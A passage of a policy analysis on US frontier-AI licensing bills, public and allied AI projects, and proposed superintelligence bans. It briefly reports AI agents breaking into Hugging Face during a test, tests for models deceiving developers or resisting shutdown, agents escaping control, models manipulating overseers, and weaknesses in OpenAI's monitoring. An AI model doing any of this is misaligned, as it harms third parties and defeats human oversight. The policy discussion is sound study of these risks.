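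The think tank concedes that restricting Mythos may have been justified. Anthropic did not object in principle to government restrictions. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### Two bills before Congress

Congress could supply such a process. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, 2025). In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which he wrote with Democrat Lori Trahan.

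| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (text of July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, from the first steps towards a training run | A model above 10^26 FLOP, from the start of training; more duties for developers with both high revenue and high spending |
| Regulator | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Commerce and an Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Before training | Join a government testing programme | Register, if revenue exceeds $50 million and AI spending reaches $1 billion over three years |
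| Power to stop a release | Only if the developer has not taken part in the programme | Emergency orders |
| Power to stop training or internal use | None | Emergency orders |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for failing to report; $10,000 a day for failing to register; up to $10 million a day, or prison, for defying an emergency order |

S. 2938 would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Officials would run classified tests for behaviour such as deceiving the developer or resisting shutdown. But the tests have no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model even if it did badly on all of them.

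The Senate bill would prepare for stronger rules by requiring the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A laboratory that planned to keep its model private might argue that it was exempt, because the bill covers systems built "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported in March that Senator Marsha Blackburn had joined as a sponsor, which improved the bill's chances in committee, though the industry's opposition might still stop it.

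The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than developers. A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed auditor. At least every six months, the auditor would report on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, at an acceptable level. "Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks. That standard could be too lenient for a laboratory pursuing superintelligence, because its founders may expect benefits so large that they seem to justify almost any risk.

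### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and the risk must be present or impending. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close, the order can come first.
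2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. This is useful when AI helps to build AI, because a company could not escape the order by training a successor on the suspended model's answers. It is less clear whether the order would cover a successor trained on data from elsewhere, using a training program that the suspended model had written.

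The laboratory with no revenue and a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP could receive an emergency order, because the power to issue one covers every frontier developer. It would also have to report any loss of control or theft of weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, or risk a fine. California's law requires much less of this laboratory.

But the Secretary might not know about the danger in time. The laboratory would not have to register, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, because those duties apply only to companies that meet both a revenue and a spending requirement. SSI could spend billions of dollars and remain in the lowest tier until it sold something. Removing the revenue requirement would solve this, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would.

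The requirement that a risk be imminent is also hard to apply to systems that are difficult to control. Agents may escape with little warning, while a project slowly approaching superintelligence may look dangerous for years without any one disaster being imminent. Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the Act's thresholds but never lower them, even though better algorithms make dangerous models cheaper to train. Under S. 2938, Congress would have to approve any new definition of an advanced system.

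Under the FRONTIER Act, the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. This looks like a response to the events of June. A president could probably still use export controls by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and make companies report more incidents. The July text would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in areas such as safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's version would override only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

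### OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law, on the day Trump signed his order. The plan would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test them and recommend safeguards, but it could not "approve or block deployments". If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

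This avoids the worst problem of a slow licensing office, where good products wait for months while officials catch up. But an underfunded office would then have no influence. OpenAI argues that democratic institutions, not any single company, should decide how fast AI develops. It is hard to see how those institutions could do so if the company always makes the final decision on release.

The plan covers internal work better. Certified outside assessors would regularly examine the most capable models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement, and would report to the government. But companies would have to report only safety incidents "involving deployed models". Six weeks after the plan came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A law with that wording might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

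### Free speech and fair procedure

Requiring a licence to publish something can violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that blocks speech before it happens. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel decided in 1999 that his source code was expression and the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the ruling never became a firm precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

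Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. Still, a scientist who published weights so that others could check an experiment would have a reasonable argument for protection. A training run inside a private data centre communicates nothing to anyone, so licences for training and internal use should be easier to defend in court than licences for publication. They would also cover models used only in-house, which release licences miss.

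Even when the government may require permission, it must act fairly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. Anthropic had few of these protections under the June ban on Claude. The FRONTIER Act offers more, requiring written reasons, an opportunity to respond and notice to Congress within three days. The Secretary would also have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported the order.

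However, that hearing takes place within the Commerce Department. For up to 45 days, a court could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never review the evidence. The usual defence of such a delay is that a model about to cause a disaster can't wait for a trial. The bill also bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. But a wrongful order could still cost a company a great deal, and the power would be easier to accept if a court could review the evidence within days.

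### Capture and concentrated power

Big companies may welcome a licence that keeps out smaller ones. Smith warns that complicated rules could keep a few firms dominant. He also notes that most people who understand frontier AI work in industry and universities, so the regulator would have to hire from the companies it supervised or depend on their advice. This can lead to *regulatory capture*, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it regulates.

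The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to prove their independence from the AI industry. An auditor can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But developers choose their own auditors, who will want to be hired again, and the bill protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The threat of losing a licence would therefore be the main deterrent to lenient audits. Having a regulator assign auditors to developers would be a simple improvement.

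Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing the development of AI models would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to build them. People inside those organisations could use a model in full, while everyone else got a restricted version or nothing. Others would then try to seize or steal that power. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep the technology widely available, so that society could defend itself.

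The common reply is that the cost of training already excludes almost everybody. This answers only part of the objection, because companies that publish their weights let millions of people use models they could never afford to train, and a strict release licence could end this. But regulating uses does little about a system that nobody can control, since the harm may not come from anyone's decision to use it.

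Howard's objection is most convincing against a licence that covers release alone. If a regulator blocks a model's release because it is too powerful, the developer may still use it to write software, trade on markets or build the next model. The decision then protects people from criminals who would have used the model, but it increases the developer's advantage over everyone else. A licence that also covered internal use would remove much of that advantage. Congress could also require an antitrust review, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did for commercial reactors.

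### Universities and non-profits

Besides the licence fee, an applicant has to pay for security staff, lawyers and people to run tests, and may have to leave expensive chips idle while it waits for a decision. A company can recover these costs from customers, but a university or charity with no product has to find a donor or do less research.

Few universities could afford to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, so the two bills would hardly affect them at present unless they joined a very large project. A university that did so and failed to cooperate would owe at least $365 million a year under S. 2938, the same minimum as Google.

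ControlAI's compute licence would affect universities more, because a well-funded university could afford a cluster of 250 chips. Tracking hardware and identifying users is not very burdensome for an institution that already gives each researcher an account. If it did prove burdensome, a regulator could pay the costs of small non-profit applicants, or offer them a simpler licence, as nuclear law does for research reactors. This help should depend on the size of the project, not on whether it makes money.

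### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless the current one passes them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a very different Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

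Those majorities are not enough to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

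Some Republicans, including Hawley, Blackburn and Obernolte, support regulation. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and more than two dozen House members have formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills. Agreeing on a single bill may be harder. Crowell & Moring lists several competing bills, including Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a working means of shutting their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause development of advanced AI until a new federal agency existed to protect the public from it. Committee leaders are also reluctant to give up their share of jurisdiction over AI, and Lau and colleagues mention a Semafor report that some were lobbying against a special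 House panel on the subject.

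## Public and international AI projects

Under a licensing system, private laboratories develop AI and the state can refuse permission. Governments could also develop AI themselves. "Public AI" can mean lending computing power to researchers, building frontier systems in a state project, or setting up one international project that nobody else may compete with, as Baruch wanted for atomic energy. At the end of 2026, many governments lend computing power. The American and European governments are not openly building frontier systems, and an international monopoly has only been proposed.

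### Computing power on loan

The United States has run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot since January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the programme, which has more than 25 private partners. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and models, and researchers and teachers apply to use them. About 900 research teams and educators used the pilot in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

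In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to help turn the pilot into a permanent service. The grant pays for a web portal, training and support, not for chips. NSF itself may shrink. Liu (2026) reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the White House wanted to cut its budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion for 2027.

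California is further behind. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, also created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), the consortium was still preparing a survey of the state's computing resources on 1 December 2026, so the cluster is still only a plan.

Europe already has large public supercomputers. Germany's JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026 and Switzerland's Alps tenth, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). JUPITER has about 24,000 specialised NVIDIA chips and Alps nearly 11,000. The European Union also helps pay for "AI factories", which offer computing power and training to researchers and small companies. HPE is building a €55 million machine for one of them, HammerHAI in Stuttgart.

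Switzerland has also built a model. Its two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on Alps and published the weights in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) ≈ 6.3×10^24 FLOP

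Apertus was trained with about a sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP at which American state laws begin to apply. It is good evidence that public bodies can build an open language model, but it is too small to show much about how they would handle a dangerous one.

### The Genesis Mission

The biggest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy leads it. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The White House asked Congress for a further $1.2 billion in 2027 for the department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request, and a Senate draft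 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work.

So far, Genesis looks more like a bigger NAIRR than the Manhattan Project, to which officials and journalists have compared it. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway through which scientists choose an existing frontier model to work with. The department had awarded $250 million to 278 teams, or about $900,000 each on average, for problems such as chip design and commercial fusion. Teams usually keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

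The first supercomputer dedicated to Genesis, called Lux, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 with more than 4,000 chips. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* gives its top speed as 2×10^19 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Assume that it runs half as fast on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and that a training run achieves 40 per cent of the top speed:

(2×10^19) × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4×10^18 useful operations a second

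10^26 ÷ (4×10^18) = 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, Genesis gets only half of Lux's computing time, and the chip maker AMD, which helped pay for the machine, gets the rest. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 19 months and leave no time for other Genesis projects.

The department has much larger plans. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 chips at Argonne National Laboratory, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. Nine months later Argonne was asking companies how they might help build and finance a centre of that size. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months.

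Private laboratories can raise such sums much faster. SSI has raised over $7 billion without a product, more than the agencies' stated commitment to all of Genesis. OpenAI negotiated a single financing round of up to $40 billion. Companies supply a third of the $7.5 billion committed to Genesis, so the programme depends on the firms that a public alternative might be meant to balance.

Even so, lending computing power at this scale can be useful. Much of the safety research that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect needs far less computation than training a frontier model. A university with a few hundred borrowed chips could attempt it without having to sell the result.

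### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted the government to rely on companies rather than a laboratory of its own, by offering AI and data-centre companies long contracts and giving their equipment orders priority.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a more extreme version, in which the American government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. She notes that the government might not need to buy the companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence. Reserving the best chips for the project could stop everyone else from training frontier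 models, though lawyers disagree about how far the Act extends. S. 2938, the Senate bill on AI testing, would have officials study nationalisation among other options.

Her central safeguard is a board of civilian technical experts with binding powers granted by Congress. Staff would present a safety case before starting a training run, beginning the later stages of training, using the model inside the project, or giving it access to more systems or data. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so any two could block a step.

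A technician could stop a training run without a manager's approval by calling a designated colleague, who would halt it. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Managers would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would decide whether training resumed. Toyota gives its production workers a similar power to stop the line. A saboteur could abuse this power, but could stop training only briefly without a manager's support.

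Several of the safeguards are meant to get bad news to the people in charge. Staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computation, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying the government's system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously. One team would audit the project's safety practices, and another would only estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Analysts tracking Chinese progress would work separately from the builders, who might otherwise exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

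The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its research. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A separate laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement, such as chips that block forbidden computations, in case the project found that it could not continue safely.

Nobody yet knows how to write a watertight safety case for a system much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. A project that obeyed her rules might therefore stop well short of AGI, while the commission wanted a project that would reach AGI first. Congress could also easily create the project without the binding board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of her models for that board, can inspect nuclear weapons plants and make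 recommendations, but the Department of Energy may reject them.

### An American-led partnership

Many people who want governments to share the work call for a "CERN for AI". CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries pool money for particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. The name can be misleading because some proposals would only give scientists a large shared computer, while others would put all frontier development in one place.

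In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper released in July 2025, Belfield (2024) calls CERN a poor model because particle physics has little military value. He prefers the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which the United States leads, allies share the cost and Lockheed Martin is the main contractor. His partnership would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies such as the Netherlands and France. Several of these countries make chips or the machines that produce them.

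Governments and companies would jointly pay for the chips and data centres, and the companies could profit from the results. Belfield leaves the exact funding and structure for the members to negotiate. The main data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. He considers giving every country a vote, or weighting votes by money as the International Monetary Fund does, but expects the American government to reject any system in which it could be outvoted. It would therefore make the final decisions, though allies could object or leave.

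The partnership would assess risks before each training run and test the model before, during and after training. It would not release a model until tests had shown it to be safe. Its security would have to withstand foreign intelligence services, which Belfield thought no AI company could do in 2024. Members could use the finished model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. He compared this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships low-grade fuel to power stations, with inspectors making sure nobody misuses it.

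If a pilot went well, the members would build larger clusters every year or two and gradually absorb private and national projects. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, until a newer generation arrived. Belfield would not forbid companies to train frontier models, but these limits on chip sales would affect companies that wanted to stay at the frontier much as a ban would.

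He ranks this partnership against private and national projects on seven properties:

| Type of project | Comes first for | Comes second for | Comes last for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by companies | Feasibility | Avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| Run by one country | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse |
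| Shared by the United States and its allies | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Security | Feasibility |

The allied project does best on five of the seven properties, but the rankings are Belfield's judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on the question. The rankings also don't show how large the differences are. If an allied project is only slightly safer than a national one but much harder to set up, ranking first on safety may not matter much.

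History gives little reason to expect that the leading country would treat its partners well. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, and that after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb and a say in decisions. The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two Claude models applied to allies as well as rivals. An ally that had paid for a cluster in the United States could not take it along if it left in protest.

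The financial argument for sharing depends on costs continuing to rise. Belfield estimated that a training run of 10^29 FLOP, possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to make even the largest companies hesitate. He conceded that better algorithms or trouble with further scaling would weaken the argument. Public projects are also far behind. Belfield expected clusters of 100,000 chips to train the frontier models of about 2025, but in mid-2026 Argonne was still looking for investors in a cluster of that size.

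### Proposals that include China

Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of theft. He would offer Chinese officials evidence instead, such as edited test results and notice of large training runs, and perhaps let them inspect the site.

*Multinational AGI Consortium*, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, is more ambitious. The consortium would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could continue to build narrow systems. A worldwide moratorium would achieve little without China, so China would almost certainly have to join. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not try to show that governments would agree to this. Some people who want to ban superintelligence see a global project of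 this kind as a condition for eventually lifting the ban.

A looser arrangement would let China and the United States each keep its own AGI. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that the two could work together to stop others from building it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. China and the United States would promise other countries a share of the wealth from AGI and use surveillance and hacking to catch anyone who broke the rules.

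Two countries could reach such a bargain more easily than two hundred. Neither side would have to show the other its models, which removes Belfield's main objection. But most of the world would have to accept the surveillance and trust two governments to share the benefits later. The essay recognises that power would be more concentrated if fewer parties held AGI, and that a hostile actor who seized one of the systems might be impossible to dislodge.

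### Would a public project be more cautious?

The best argument for a public project is that it would not have to rush a product to market. A government could set one standard for when to pause, and no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring it. It could also pay for safety work that customers would never notice.

However, a public project has to please its funders. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told FedScoop in November 2026 that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress, and has been giving its members demonstrations while they decide on his budget. He also presents the programme as part of a competition with China. A director who needs money every year may find it as hard to announce a long pause as a chief executive does.

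The Manhattan Project took risks even though it had no customers. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that its leaders accepted a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and that some of the scientists later blamed the project's haste on exaggerated reports of German and Soviet progress. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place that July.

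Military aims would make a pause even harder, because generals and ministers would worry about what a rival was doing during it. Genesis is a civilian programme, but the Defense Department expects to contribute more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). If both sums count towards the agencies' $5 billion, the military provides about 30 per cent of it. One of the programme's official challenges is to use AI agents to design weapons components faster.

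So a public project would be free to be cautious but wouldn't necessarily have a reason to be. The reason would have to come from rules such as Hastings-Woodhouse's binding board, and a private laboratory under a strict licence could have those too.

### Public ownership and public consent

In a democracy, a state project answers to elected politicians. Inspectors general and congressional auditors can examine its spending, and voters can remove the government that runs it. SSI's decisions face no comparable checks. An allied project would also be debated in several parliaments, and Belfield expects that having to persuade partners would lead to better evidence and fewer reckless decisions.

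Secrecy could cancel much of this advantage. The Manhattan Project's managers hid its funds from Congress, the cabinet and the vice-president, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. An AI project that had to protect its models from foreign spies would also need to be very secret. Belfield describes staff with security clearances working in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, and he warns that secrecy has led governments to believe in imaginary dangers. In the 1950s, American officials feared a "bomber gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

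The countries that Belfield names have about 760 million people, out of more than eight billion in the world. Everyone else would have no vote on the project's decisions, though a system that escaped the project's control would endanger them too. Under his plan, even most of the 760 million would belong to countries without a vote. Like the residents of Cambridge, the members could accept the risk only for themselves.

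A more serious worry is that the handful of people controlling the most capable AI in existence might use it to manipulate voters or evade the officials meant to supervise them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for responding to a coup attempt by people within the project, which might involve shutting systems down or sending in the military. That plan would be of little use if the president or senior officers were part of the coup. Including allies in the project should help, since plotters would have to deceive several governments. But the allies would need their own staff inside the data centres to notice anything, and the American government might not allow that.

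### Does one project end the race?

Combining the leading projects would at least reduce the number of chances for disaster. Suppose that four companies each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and that these chances are independent:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.185

If four companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does is about 18.5 per cent. A single, equally careful project would have a 5 per cent chance. It could be more than three times as likely to lose control as each company, and the total risk would still be slightly lower. The advantage would be smaller if the companies tended to make the same mistakes, because they would then be more likely to fail together.

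That calculation leaves out how other countries would react. If the United States merged its laboratories into a national AGI project, the Chinese government would have good reason to start its own. According to Belfield, a rival that expects to lose the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or use threats and sabotage. He thinks an allied project would look less like preparation for a surprise attack, because it would be difficult to persuade several governments to join such an attack in secret. He also expects an allied project to have a long lead, which would leave time for safety work.

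It is uncertain how long that lead would last. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. Belfield relies on keeping the best chips from China, but a Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, has led the world ranking since June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. The ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, which matters little for AI, so LineShine does not put China ahead in training models. But it is still a reason to doubt that export controls will hold a rival back for long.

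A single project would also narrow the range of ideas. Belfield acknowledges that it might impose one approach to training on everyone and would be more bureaucratic than the market. If one agency had controlled all the computing power when most researchers saw little promise in deep neural networks, it might never have funded work on them. A single project could likewise fail to fund an unfashionable method for keeping AI under control.

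Competition also produces critics. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that its own staff had missed. A central project would probably want to hire the same experts, and secrecy laws might stop them from publishing what they found. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each line of safety research its own team. This would preserve some variety, but all the teams would depend on the same leaders for money and chips. Researchers outside the project would need computing power that its leaders could not take away, which a public programme such as NAIRR could provide.

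## Bans on superintelligence

Some politicians and researchers think nobody should try to build very powerful AI yet, not even a cautious public project. Two proposals set out how governments could stop it. A bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligence, defined by what it can do. A draft treaty would limit computation, put large groups of AI chips under supervision and restrict some research.

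### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks.

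Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. By then they had narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", in the words of a press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. An AI that only equalled people would no longer qualify. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, even if it is limited in other ways.

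The ban would permanently prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding superintelligence, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01. The ban on funding could threaten SSI's investors as well as SSI. HK01 reports that the ban would also cover systems with "precursor" abilities, such as evading shutdown, attacking computers without authorisation, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, or recursive self-improvement.

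The House bill would impose a separate pause on *advanced AI*, which it generally defines as a system trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department.

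After the pause, the bill would set up a licensing system for AI short of superintelligence. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and approval before each release, and would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities.

The penalties are far harsher than the $1 million fines in California's SB 53. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting on their own, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology to be destroyed. Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on laws against developing nuclear weapons.

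The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outgrew its safeguards, and claims that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour them. The claim was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training that summer. But OpenAI had decided for itself when to resume, and the sponsors want to change that.

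### Existing models and research

The definition of superintelligence is arguably vague. "Human performance" could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and whether a system qualifies also depends on how a court divides human ability into domains. Existing models probably don't exceed professionals across most domains. OpenAI's agents, for example, still need frequent human help with longer research tasks. The 3 September wording could well have covered existing models, since they already match people at a broad range of tasks.

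The rules on precursor abilities are more likely to cover existing models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out an unauthorised attack, which is a listed ability. It is less clear whether existing models are capable of recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes this as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Claude does much of Anthropic's research under human supervision, so it would probably fall outside that description, but Casar's phrase "AI building AI" could cover it.

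It is also unclear what would happen to models already in use. Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and Tom's Guide reports that the new department could order a dangerous system modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. But the pause would forbid modifications before the department was ready to order them. Read literally, the pause would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault. Congress could solve this by allowing repairs that do not make a model more capable.

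Supporters of the bill can reply that the department would turn the broad definition into specific tests. That would help, but nobody yet knows how to write tests that a determined developer couldn't get around. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers limits on particular abilities, such as an AI copying itself without help or doing a large share of today's intellectual work. He finds them attractive because they address the danger directly, but thinks limits on computation are easier to verify.

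The vagueness matters most when somebody could go to prison. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer surprised by a new ability, as OpenAI was with GPT-4, would therefore have a reasonable defence, but one who kept training after clear warning signs in internal tests would not.

The ban applies to any "person or entity", and neither the sponsors' summary nor the accounts in The Standard, HK01 and Tom's Guide mention an exemption for research. A university that trained an advanced model would presumably need the same permission as a company. The ban therefore avoids the loophole in the European Union's AI Act for models that developers never sell. But it could also outlaw safety research on models that scientists deliberately train to misbehave. A narrow exemption for small, isolated models would protect most of this research while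 still banning large projects that lack permission.

In November 2026 the bill was still in committee in both chambers. Like the two licensing bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters, but gives it poor odds in a Republican Congress. The day after the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, urged Democrats to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new Congress. But Democrats will not have the votes to override a veto by the president, who told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

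### A treaty that counts chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, because Scher and colleagues think superintelligence might follow within months or a few years. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

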